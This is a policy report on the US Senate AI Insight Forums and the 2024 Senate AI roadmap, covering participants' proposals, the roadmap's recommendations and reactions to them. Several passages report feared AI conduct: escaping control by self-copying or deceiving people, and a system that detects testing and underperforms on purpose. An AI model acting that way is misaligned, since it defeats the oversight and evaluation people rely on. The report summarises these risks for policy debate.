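Reporters learned less about the hour on solutions, and some participants told Miller they wanted more time for it. The proposals are clearest in the written statements, which 16 of the 17 participants submitted. The hosts limited each statement to five pages.

Three participants wanted developers to show that advanced AI is safe before going ahead, though they set this requirement at different stages. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, wanted it met before release, as with aircraft and medicines. Because "safe" is too vague a standard, he would start with "red lines", things that a developer must prove a system will never do, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. Regulators would remove from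 the market any system that crossed a red line. Every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator shut it down.

Russell accepted that a system could pass these tests and still do harm. He expected the rules to push companies to research ways of making AI predictable. But he wrote that the internal workings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are largely impossible to understand. If so, developers may be unable to supply the proofs, and a strict version of his rule could keep such models off the market until research makes the proofs possible.

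In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wanted proof of safety before developers fully train a dangerous system, not just before they release it. He worried that a system could escape control by copying itself or deceiving people, and that people could use a controllable one to seize power. Regulators often cannot know what a system can do before it exists, so he would use the computing power used to train it as a rough guide. He also wanted a regulator to have a one-way off-switch, because a developer might refuse to turn off a system that was making it money.

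Bourgon went furthest, calling for an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Enforcement would rely on advanced chips, which are hard to obtain and needed by developers in large numbers. The United States would register where the chips are and who owns them, and would explore an alliance to confine the most advanced ones to a limited number of monitored sites. Governments and militaries would not be exempt.

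His nearer-term requests were more modest. Companies would test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce. The institute could stop development if it found a national security emergency.

The two AI companies wrote mainly about their own policies. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, said that the systems of 2023 posed no imminent concern, but that later ones might. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorts models by their potential to cause catastrophe and requires stricter safeguards at each level. If the safeguards fall behind, the company has to pause training. Kaplan hoped that such policies would become a test case for regulation. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, made no requests of Congress and described a team that would track four dangers: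 persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI acting autonomously.

Ng opposed rules based on computing power. He compared AI models to electric motors. A large motor can do more damage than a small one, but either can run a dangerous medical device, so he argued that it makes sense to regulate the device. He also wanted stricter rules for applications that reach more people, and more openness from large platforms. A motor does not choose what to do, so the comparison fits Bengio's main worry, a system that acts on its own, less well than it fits misuse, which depends on what a person builds.

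Casado (2023) argued in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that the greatest dangers were alarmism, restrictions on open-source AI and falling behind China. He said that open code is safer because many people can check it for flaws. He also wrongly claimed that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their answers. Kaplan, whose company works on the problem, called it "very difficult" in his statement for the same meeting, and Russell called the models black boxes.

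Other participants wanted Congress to begin with harms AI was already causing. Haven (2023), who directs the research institute Data & Society, accepted in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* that a doomsday scenario was possible but saw no evidence that justified putting it first. She wrote that policymakers who feared nuclear war had known what nuclear weapons do, whereas claims about future AI could not be proved or disproved. She thought laws against present harms would also protect people later by setting up testing, reporting and the option not to use a system at all.

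Fidutam, a civil society group with more than 1,500 members, made a similar case in its *AI Insight Forum Statement*. Its president, Okezue Bell, told Miller that one of the most contentious topics in the room was whether AGI should be the main doomsday scenario. Fidutam complained that wealthy people focused on long-term risk were diverting support from groups working on algorithmic injustice. But it also consulted the Future of Life Institute about AGI, and called the choice between near-term and long-term risks false.

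Rocco Casagrande contributed experimental evidence, which the debate otherwise lacked. He chaired Gryphon Scientific, a company that tested language models for Anthropic and other developers to see whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. He reported in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) that the models could accurately answer almost all of Gryphon's several dozen questions at least some of the time. Versions that simulated models from several months to a year earlier did significantly worse, so he expected the danger to grow.

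A model can answer accurately without giving an attacker more help than a search engine does. To test for extra help, Gryphon and the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did better on the operational side of the plan, but not significantly better on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because there were so few teams, and said that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment. His evidence is a partial answer to Haven, because it shows that people can test at least one route to catastrophe. Haven made the same point when she cited tests of whether AI could design poisons to argue for mandatory testing.

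The table compares the positions of 11 participants.

| Participant | View of catastrophic risk | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, University of Montreal | Misuse or loss of control could endanger all of humanity | Proof of safety before full training; a regulator's off-switch; several public non-profit AI labs |
| Russell, Berkeley | Building AGI with present knowledge is an unacceptable risk | Proof of safety before release; red lines; an international coordinating body |
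| Bourgon, MIRI | Extinction is likely if AI surpasses people before anyone solves alignment | A licensing office; a chip registry; a global coalition |
| Kaplan, Anthropic | No imminent concern in 2023, but future systems may be dangerous | Company safety policies as a test case for regulation |
| Mądry, OpenAI | Serious, and in need of measurement | None for Congress |
| Ng, AI Fund | The chance of extinction is vanishingly small | Rules for applications; openness from large platforms; funds for agencies to estimate risks |
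| Casado, Andreessen Horowitz | Alarm rests on little or no data | No licensing; no restrictions on open-source AI |
| Omaar, ITIF | Unproven, but policymakers should prepare | An institute to define AGI, detect it and plan a response |
| Haven, Data & Society | Possible, but not a reason to neglect present harms | Laws on present harms; mandatory testing; a public say in how companies develop AI |
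| Fidutam (Okezue Bell) | AGI is one plausible route to disaster among several | Clearer algorithms; risk criteria for each type of AI system |
| Casagrande, Gryphon Scientific | AI could soon give real help to someone planning a biological attack | Continual testing of models; larger controlled experiments |

### The argument over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends rules to its own advantage. In AI policy, critics accuse large companies of encouraging fear of catastrophe so that lawmakers will adopt rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Casado wrote that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit licensing at the expense of startups. Ng accused some large companies of trying to "pull up the ladder" behind them. Ng also thought that non-profits could use such fears to raise money to fight "phantoms", and that individuals could use them to earn speaking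 fees. He acknowledged that some people who promoted these fears were sincere.

Omaar told Miller that the participants discussed whether alarm about AI came from real fear or from motives like these. Other attendees said the capture theory was quickly shut down, but did not say by whom or how. Ng and Casado may well have left unpersuaded.

The theory explains this group's motives poorly. The strictest proposals came from two professors and a non-profit, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asked for licensing in its statement. Bengio's plan for publicly funded labs would create competitors for the companies. The best evidence for the theory is Kaplan's hope that policies like Anthropic's would become a prototype for regulation, since a company has an advantage under rules modelled on its own.

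A rule can protect large companies even if nobody intended it to. Licensing costs money, and a small developer would struggle to meet Russell's demands on open-source models. Bengio's threshold would reduce the problem by applying looser controls to systems trained with little computing power. It would not satisfy Casado, who wanted powerful open models to stay free of such controls too.

The chair was more receptive to the case for open-source AI. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed open-source competition as something that could improve safety if leading developers took a more open approach.

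### What the official summary left out

That was one of four points on which Schumer thought everyone could agree. Another was that AI could bring great benefits but also immediate and long-term risks. A third was that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against both kinds of risk, to prevent a race to the bottom among unscrupulous companies. The last was that research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government had a role in making sure it happened quickly.

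Five months later, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group summarised the session in one paragraph of the roadmap's appendix. The group wrote that participants "varied substantially" in their concern about catastrophic and existential risks. It reported that participants agreed more research was needed, including standard baselines for assessing risk, and that several wanted to keep the focus on existing harms. It concluded that participants "mostly agreed" that managing risk required more research and collaboration.

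In their summary, the hosts left out the call for enforceable guardrails, the federal role in alignment research, the argument over open-source AI and Casagrande's evidence on biology. They also omitted every proposal for regulation, including proof of safety, licensing, red lines, the off-switch and the chip registry, and did not report that three participants wanted the government to be able to stop the development or sale of dangerous systems. The hosts addressed rules for risky AI separately, in the roadmap's recommendations.

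The summary may still describe what the participants agreed on more accurately than Schumer did. Casado had warned against "overbearing regulations" and is unlikely to have endorsed new guardrails. Research was easier to agree on. Ng wanted agencies to estimate the risks, Haven wanted mandatory testing, Casagrande wanted bigger experiments and Bourgon wanted money for evaluations. But the summary omits their disagreement about what should follow from a bad result.

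Bourgon's written statement for the forum proved more useful to MIRI than the summary. Two days after the hosts published the roadmap, MIRI sent comments on a framework for extreme AI risks to the office of Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican. MIRI (2024) introduced its views in that letter, *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, by pointing to Bourgon's statement.

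## What the Senate roadmap of May 2024 says

On 15 May 2024, five months after the last forum, the four hosts, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in their own names. The Senate never voted on it, and it is not binding. The group described the contents as "areas of consensus" that deserved consideration by both parties, not as "an exhaustive menu of policy proposals".

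The hosts addressed most of their recommendations to "the relevant committees", usually without naming them, and some to federal agencies and companies. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer told senators that "it's the committees that do the legislating" and that committee leaders from both parties should use the roadmap as a foundation for bills. He hoped to pass some legislation by the end of the year and did not want bills that were ready to wait for the others.

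The hosts had come together partly because AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. But after almost a year they handed the work back to the committees, as Lazzaro (2024) pointed out in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*. Their only advice on jurisdiction was that committees should collaborate often and agree on definitions of key terms.

### The eight areas

The recommendations fill 16 pages, under eight headings that match the subjects of the last eight forums. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counted more than 80 recommendations. Innovation comes first and takes up about a quarter of the space.

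| Area | Main subjects | Firmest request |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Research, chips, testing, defence AI, help for small businesses | Spend at least $32 billion a year; pass the CREATE AI Act |
| Workforce | Retraining, consulting workers, skilled immigration, job losses | Develop legislation on retraining |
| High-impact uses | Civil rights and consumer law, health care, housing, finance, children, self-driving cars | Develop legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
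| Elections and democracy | Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content | Companies to put protections in place before the 2024 election |
| Privacy and liability | Personal data in AI systems; who answers for harm | A comprehensive federal privacy law |
| Transparency and copyright | Disclosure of AI use, training data, use of a person's likeness | Consider legislation on several of these subjects |
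| AI risks | Testing, rules based on capabilities, open and closed models | Develop legislation on research into managing risks |
| National security | Cyber capabilities, military talent, AGI, bioweapons, export controls | Develop legislation on cyber capabilities and on international research |

### How firm the requests are

The hosts' choice of verb shows how much they could agree on. In the strongest passages, they supported a sum of money or a bill. More often, they encouraged committees to "develop legislation" or, more weakly, to "consider" it. In the weakest passages, they asked only whether anything was needed. On liability, for example, they wanted committees to look at whether the law needed new standards or just a clearer account of those it already had.

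The hosts asked committees to evaluate whether best practices are needed on how far to automate different tasks, given that some high-impact tasks may need a human involved. In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that they are, and gave the launch of nuclear weapons as his example. He suspected that the hosts had added qualifiers to every sentence until nobody objected.

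The roadmap calls for $32 billion a year for AI outside defence, a figure the hosts took from a federal commission. They wanted to reach that level "as soon as possible", with emergency funding to make up the difference from current spending. Schumer described this on the Senate floor as a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding", which overstates the request, because the government was already spending part of that amount. The hosts listed what they wanted to fund, including the AI Safety Institute, but not how much each item should get. They gave no total for defence, though Schumer said a similar amount could go there, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

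The hosts also cited six pending bills. The only one they asked the Senate to pass outright was the CREATE AI Act, which would authorise a national resource to give researchers access to computing power and data. They supported one section of a bill on AI in finance and were "encouraged by" a bill that would measure how automation affects jobs. They cited two more bills as models for prize competitions. The sixth would let small businesses spend certain government-backed loans on software. None of the six appears in the sections on AI risks and national security.

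A policy group can use a sentence in the roadmap, even one with a weak verb, to show a committee that two senators from each party, one of them the majority leader, thought the group's subject deserved attention. But an opponent can cite the same sentence as evidence that the senators had not agreed on a law.

### The section on AI risks

In their introduction, the hosts included "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought them together, but they avoided such language after that. Mowshowitz found the words "catastrophic" and "existential" only once each, in the appendix's summary of the eighth forum, and found no mention of "extinction" or of people losing control of AI. News reports of the roadmap differed as a result. Michigan Public listed mitigating "potential long-term risk scenarios" among the roadmap's proposals, while Roll Call wrote that the roadmap did not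 mention extinction risks. Both were right, because the hosts proposed ways to deal with very dangerous systems without describing the catastrophes those systems might cause.

The "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" section is just over a page long. It begins with a request that companies test their systems in detail and not release any that cannot meet industry standards. Companies would be free to ignore this request, and the industry would presumably write the standards. Mowshowitz also noted that a system could do harm during training or testing, before its release.

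The hosts then turned to what the government might do. They described three ways to decide which AI systems a set of rules should cover:

- By size, such as the amount of computing power that went into training a system.
- By use, so that a system for diagnosing patients would face different rules from one that recommends films.
- By capability, meaning what the system is able to do, whatever its size or intended use.

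At the eighth forum, Bengio had argued for using computing power as a rough guide, and Ng for rules based on use. The hosts encouraged committees to consider the third option, a capabilities-based risk regime. They wanted it to cover short-, medium- and long-term risks, change as research advanced, protect companies' confidential information and leave room for innovation. They did not say which capabilities would bring a system under the rules or what the rules would require.

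Mowshowitz welcomed this as a decision to regulate AI by its capabilities rather than its use. But in the roadmap's section on high-impact uses, the hosts also suggested case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses, so they kept both approaches. The two can work together, because a bank's lending software needs rules about lending, while a general-purpose system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous whatever its maker sells it for.

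A capabilities-based regime needs reliable tests. The hosts asked committees to support several kinds of test, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), as well as auditing standards and rewards for reporting faults. Where tests cannot measure a capability directly, they asked committees to explore "proxy metrics", which are easier to measure and tend to track the capability. The hosts named no proxy in that passage, but computing power is the usual candidate.

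Readers disagreed about how far to rely on proxies. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, preferred to regulate biological risks by a system's specific capabilities. She told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that this would let most innovation in AI and biotechnology continue unhindered. Mowshowitz worried more about tests that make a system look safer than it is. Testers may write poor prompts, or the developer may remove only the narrow ability that a test measures and leave the broader one in place. A system might also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. For the largest new systems, he did not want to depend on tests alone. A law could accommodate both views by using computing power to decide which systems need close testing, and the test results to decide which rules apply.

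The hosts came closest to a safety requirement when they asked committees to develop "an analytical framework" for deciding when the government should require evaluation before release. Russell and Bengio had wanted proof of safety as a condition of going ahead. This request is at least two steps away from that, since committees would have to write the framework and Congress would then have to pass a law applying it. It is also unclear whether the developer, an outside firm or the government would evaluate systems, and what would happen if one failed.

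The hosts also suggested exploring whether AI needs an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Other industries already use such centres to pool warnings about threats. This one would connect AI companies with the federal government to help monitor risks. The hosts did not say whether companies would have to take part. Whether to release models openly or keep them closed was one of the main disputes at the forum, and the hosts asked committees to investigate how that choice affects policy.

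Only one item in the section's list is a direct request for legislation, and it concerns research into identifying and managing risks. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the main recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. It puts the information-sharing centre under further study, along with the hosts' proposals on AGI, export controls and classified AI systems.

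### Catastrophic risk under national security

Those last three proposals are in the section on national security, where the hosts put their boldest ideas about dangerous AI.

The roadmap says there is no widespread agreement on what AGI is or on the threshold for reaching it. It asks committees to define AGI with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how great the risks would be, and base policy on the results. This left committees with the question that Schumer had given each guest at the eighth forum 30 seconds to answer. The request appears in a list that also covers space debris and the energy demand of AI systems. A separate passage encourages legislation to support long-term monitoring of adversaries' AI, including AGI.

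Starting with a definition could delay everything else, because experts may never agree on one. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's group, accepted that a definition would be useful but argued in a follow-up paper that Congress should not wait for one.

The hosts were more direct about biological weapons, stating that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons". They asked committees to consider the recommendations of two federal commissions, including those on how to stop adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-aided weapons programme. That wording suggests hostile states more than lone attackers. In the innovation section, the hosts supported safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens and funding to assess and reduce the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could worsen.

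The hosts also wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if," export controls should apply to powerful AI systems. These controls restrict what companies can sell or send abroad, and the Department of Commerce already uses them for advanced technologies such as semiconductors. The hosts asked committees to investigate whether the department needs new powers for AI and whether security mechanisms on chips would be feasible.

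Export controls on AI systems would conflict with open release, because people in any country can download an open model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was pleased that the hosts had not moved against open-source AI. Mowshowitz, who reported Thierer's reaction, replied that this was true only if one ignored the implications of export controls.

In their most drastic proposal, the hosts asked for a framework to determine when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should consider it classified. Their example was the Department of Energy's treatment of Restricted Data, which covers information about nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could finish training a system and find that it was already classified.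 The company could not publish the system and might not be able to sell it. Mowshowitz wondered whether staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would need security clearances.

Such a rule could restrict a developer more than a licence would, although the hosts asked only for a framework. Export controls and classification would also address only part of catastrophic risk, because they keep a dangerous system away from adversaries but don't prevent it from escaping its developer's control.

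### What the hosts left out

The hosts did not call for developer licences, a new agency to oversee AI or any power to stop a dangerous project. They placed no duties on developers but asked committees to consider some, such as taking reasonable steps to protect children from harm online. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's follow-up paper, asked for licensing, a central authority and mandatory independent audits, and warned that leaving so much to committees could delay legislation until it was too late.

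Others welcomed largely the same omissions that critics had objected to. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that had a seat at the workforce forum, published a review, *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), which praised the hosts for taking a measured approach instead of endorsing research pauses, "expansive new regulatory schemes" or complex licensing. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, welcomed the absence of "scaremongering" and of calls for a single federal agency.

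### Civil rights and accountability groups

In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected statements on the roadmap and found civil society's reactions "almost uniformly negative", with some exceptions. Many critics thought the hosts had offered money to industry and little protection to the public.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" that diverted momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. It is hard to show that the hosts meant to stall. Committees could work on bills while the forums ran, and the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out. But the charge is partly fair as a description of the effect, because the hosts had spent almost a year on the process without drafting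 a bill. Schumer told the New York Times that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and that "we didn't want to rush this". Lazzaro answered that proposing rules after a year would hardly have been rushing, and noted that the hosts were in a hurry to spend money.

Alondra Nelson, who had taken part in the innovation forum, called the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values". She wrote that ambitious bills often lose much of their content to compromise by the end, but the hosts had started with a compromise. Her objection applies to any bipartisan forum that looks for consensus first, because committees will probably bargain the result down further. However, a stronger text without Republican support would have had little chance of reaching 60 votes in the Senate.

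Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who attended the same forum, told reporters he felt "betrayed" after joining the discussions in good faith. He and Nelson had both worked on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for the use of AI. He complained that the hosts had not built on it or on other executive branch work. He also found it telling that the groups celebrating had opposed any regulation of AI. That was true of some supporters, but several groups that wanted new laws also welcomed the roadmap.

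Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) focused on discrimination. He wrote that tenant-screening software can confuse people with similar names and attribute one person's criminal record to another, and that these errors harm Black and Latino people most. Yet the hosts had acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about unequal effects. Venzke wanted people to be told when AI helps make a decision about them, and to have a human alternative. He also objected that the hosts supported more military and intelligence AI with almost no mandatory safeguards. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two in the appendix.

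The hosts were cautious in what they said about bias, but the ACLU's account omits some of it. They wrote that AI should not violate antidiscrimination laws, and that opaque systems "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works. They also asked committees to write legislation to address any gaps. Mowshowitz thought companies should worry more about these passages than about proposals on extreme risk, because the passages could affect far more businesses.

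Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed the roadmap as a "first small step" and was glad it recognized that workers deserve a say, but she told Roll Call that the hosts had focused almost entirely on investment that would help large technology companies. Open Markets Institute's *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* similarly warned that the $32 billion might go to the companies that already dominate AI. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the real test would be whether the hosts now helped to deliver the guardrails. Several groups, including AI Now and Color of Change, responded with their own "shadow report", which Tech Policy Press discussed with some of its contributors in *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*.

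### Business and free-market groups

Business groups were much happier with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, promised to "help bring this roadmap to life". BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, praised its focus on innovation and its support for a federal privacy law.

Richards explained that the US Chamber approved of the recommendations because they matched its earlier requests. The hosts had endorsed the national research resource, a search for gaps in existing law, full funding for the CHIPS and Science Act and easier immigration for skilled workers. His reservations were that the hosts had no cohesive international strategy and had not addressed how the government would get enough expertise. The second reservation is too harsh, because the hosts recommended several programmes to recruit AI specialists.

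Hodan Omaar, who had attended the eighth forum, thought the hosts had learned from Europe's mistake of regulating before encouraging innovation. She still wanted a national plan for getting people and businesses to use AI, because research alone would not bring the technology's benefits. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank that promotes cooperation between the parties, used its statement *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* to praise the balance that the hosts had struck between AI's benefits and its dangers.

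Free-market commentators were less enthusiastic about the spending. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board called the plan a pork barrel, meaning public money that politicians hand out to win favour. It cited an estimate that private investment in American AI would reach $82 billion the following year, more than twice China's total, and asked why the government should subsidise a technology that Schumer said was changing too quickly to regulate. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, described the document as "full of aspirations and empty of much actual content", a view close to that of the ACLU and AI Now.

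Matt Mittelsteadt, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, liked the measures on talent and on clarifying existing rules, but complained that the hosts had paired them with provisions for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He meant the possible export controls and the plan to treat some AI systems like nuclear secrets. However, the hosts justified both by what an adversary might do with a powerful system, a familiar concern in national security. They also asked committees to estimate the likelihood and scale of the danger from AGI, which would help supply the evidence he found lacking.

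Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university and a guest at the second forum, read the document the opposite way. In a column that Mowshowitz quoted, he cited the hosts' support for research and for staying ahead of China as evidence that the AI safety movement had lost momentum. Cowen focused on the spending, while Mittelsteadt focused on the proposals for further study.

### Groups focused on extreme risk

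Groups that worry about extreme risk were divided, but on the whole they responded more favourably than the civil rights groups. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, applauded the four senators and was pleased that they had recognised the risks from AGI, but said the United States was far behind Europe and needed regulation as soon as possible. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was even more positive. Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, called it "an impressive achievement" to have covered current harms, innovation, national security and emerging threats together, and wanted Congress to follow the roadmap with legislation.

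Of these groups, the Center for AI Policy, which worked to reduce catastrophic risk, criticized the roadmap most harshly. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said that the hosts had produced no draft legislation after a year of listening sessions. "The roadmap has no destination," he wrote. He thought the time for gathering information was over, and his group had already published a model bill to create an office that could monitor dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

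Mowshowitz, who shares these groups' concerns, regretted the missing words but found it "hard not to consider this a win". He thought the hosts had included nearly every important proposal on extreme risk and justified them on ordinary grounds. He guessed that at least one person involved cared about extreme risk and that others were too sceptical to let the roadmap discuss it openly.

He was too generous in counting required safety testing before release among the proposals, since the hosts had asked only for a framework to decide when such a requirement would be justified. He did acknowledge that they were encouraging others to consider whether action was needed.

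Neither civil rights groups nor groups focused on extreme risk got a rule they wanted, but their tones differed, probably largely because they had different expectations. Civil rights advocates could compare the roadmap with detailed work the White House had already published, and it looked like a retreat. People worried about AGI saw it as progress that four senators from both parties had asked committees to assess the danger at all.

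### Whether educating senators was enough

Chris Lewis, president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and a guest at the privacy and liability forum, defended the process on grounds that do not depend on the roadmap's text. He hoped it had left senators better informed. He argued that they needed a "baseline of knowledge" to avoid mistakes about a developing technology, and to see which values the hosts had put first and which they had left out.

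There is some evidence for this, since Schumer said that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum. But the knowledge was uneven, because very few of them attended the forum on AI risks.

The roadmap was of little use to senators who had not attended the forums, because it contains many questions but few of the arguments that guests made in answer to them. A senator who reads the passage on AGI learns that experts are uncertain, but not why some expect a disaster and others think one extremely unlikely. To find that out, the senator would have to read the guests' written statements.

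Rumman Chowdhury, a guest at the first forum, told Roll Call that the hosts were unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year. "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document," she said of the roadmap. Even so, she thought they could have dealt with particular problems, such as the use of AI in criminal justice.

Lewis did not think education was enough either. He criticised the hosts for doing too little about competition and for having no vision of how to oversee AI. He wanted an expert regulator for digital platforms. His point that AI keeps changing also weakens his defence of the forums, because what senators learned in autumn 2023 would soon be out of date.

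## How policy groups' proposals fared on the way into the roadmap

Almost every guest at the last eight forums gave the four hosts a written statement, so outsiders can trace a request from the guest's statement, through Schumer's account of the meeting, to the roadmap. Three requests had very different results. A think tank asked for $32 billion a year for AI research, and the hosts adopted the figure almost unchanged. Speakers who feared a catastrophe asked for mandatory testing or licensing, and the hosts instead asked committees to develop a framework. Civil rights advocates wanted a duty to test AI systems for discrimination, and the hosts mostly just acknowledged that "some have concerns".

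### The $32 billion

The figure comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body that Congress created through a defence law. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Ylli Bajraktari was its executive director. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of the commission's final report, urged Congress to keep doubling its yearly spending on AI research and development outside defence, from $1 billion in the 2020 fiscal year to $32 billion by 2026. The target is five doublings of $1 billion, so it reflects how fast the commissioners thought funding should grow more than what particular projects would cost.

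In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending over the coming years.

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021, the year the commission finished its work. According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), he would lead it and Work would join its board. SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Two years after the announcement, Schmidt and Bajraktari filled SCSP's four forum seats between them.

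Bajraktari's first request at the second forum, on innovation, was for the money. "Congress must appropriate $32 billion", he wrote in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, citing the commission's recommendation. He also told the senators that his think tank, SCSP, was "carrying forward the mission and work" of the commission. He could therefore present SCSP's main request as the advice of a bipartisan body that Congress had set up.

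Halfway through the forum, Schumer took up the figure, telling reporters that the participants had agreed on government funding and that "now we say at least $32 billion", according to FedScoop. He seemed to want the whole sum for the National AI Research Resource, the project in the CREATE AI Act. Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023) reported, more plausibly, that $32 billion was the minimum for a range of such programmes.

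Schumer's accounts differ on who endorsed the $32 billion figure. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, he said almost all the experts wanted "robust, sustained federal investment", and he gave $32 billion as the commission's estimate of the cost. On the Senate floor the next day, he said just about everybody in the room considered that figure "a floor, not a ceiling". It is unclear how many of the 21 guests had a view on the amount and how many simply wanted more money.

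Schmidt repeated the request at the ninth forum with a new justification. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, he wrote that $32 billion would match Cold War spending as a share of the economy. The commission had used that measure for a different target, which was to raise all federal research spending to at least 1 per cent of GDP.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap called for "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" and cited the commission. But the group dropped the 2026 deadline and changed "research and development" to "innovation". Because of the second change, a sum that the commission had meant for research would also have to cover the group's other priorities, such as election security grants and new computer systems for government.

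The rest of Bajraktari's statement did less well.

| What SCSP requested | What the hosts wrote in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence | Reach that level "as soon as possible" |
| Full funding for the science programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act | Fund the accounts that still lack money, especially those related to AI |
| A national AI research resource | Pass the CREATE AI Act and pay for the resource |
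| A higher cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers | Consider legislation on high-skilled immigration |
| A national commission on automation and the future of work | No commission, but encouragement for a bill to measure automation's effect on jobs |
| A White House technology council, with an office to analyse global competition | Nothing |
| In the longer term, perhaps a central authority for AI issues that cut across sectors | Nothing |

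The hosts supported all three funding requests but none of the proposals for new institutions. Even a group with four seats and close ties to the senators did not get everything it wanted into the text.

Including the spending target in the roadmap did not secure the funding either. In September 2024, SCSP (2024) complained that federal spending still fell far short of the target. Senate Commerce Committee figures show that federal investment in AI research rose from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $3.32 billion in 2025. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that the commission's schedule called for $16 billion by then, and concludes that the original target may no longer be feasible.

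### Mandatory testing and licensing

At the first forum, Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, told Miller that this left only the questions of what to regulate and how, but those questions proved difficult.

The guests who feared catastrophe wanted developers to prove that advanced systems were safe. Their proposals included Max Tegmark's audits, Stuart Russell's "red lines" and Malo Bourgon's licensing office.

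In his closing statement at the eighth forum, Schumer reduced these to a general call to "create and enforce guardrails", and the summary in the roadmap's appendix left out even that call.

In the main text of the same document, the hosts returned to compulsory testing, asking committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". Two elements of the original proposals survived: testing would come before release, and the government might make it compulsory. But developers no longer had the burden of proof, and there was no licensing requirement. The hosts acknowledged that "multiple potential risk regimes were proposed" but did not say who had proposed them.

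The hosts' preference for rules based on what a system can do is hard to credit to the safety advocates alone, because other guests had suggested something similar. Schmidt wanted thresholds for future capabilities, with a pause to decide what to do once a model reached one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic had described a similar company policy. Schmidt's main interest was national security, and he disclosed that he had invested in many AI companies. His support may have made the idea easier for Republicans to accept than if it had come only from people who wanted to stop AI development.

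### Civil-rights duties

Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, wanted regulation requiring companies to test AI tools before and after deployment, much as builders have to assess a project's effect on the environment. He told Miller that AI was a "force multiplier for discrimination, racism, and hate". He gave the example of two activists who made 85,000 automated calls during the 2020 election, largely to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. With AI, he said, they could have chosen their targets more precisely and cloned his voice to sound trustworthy.

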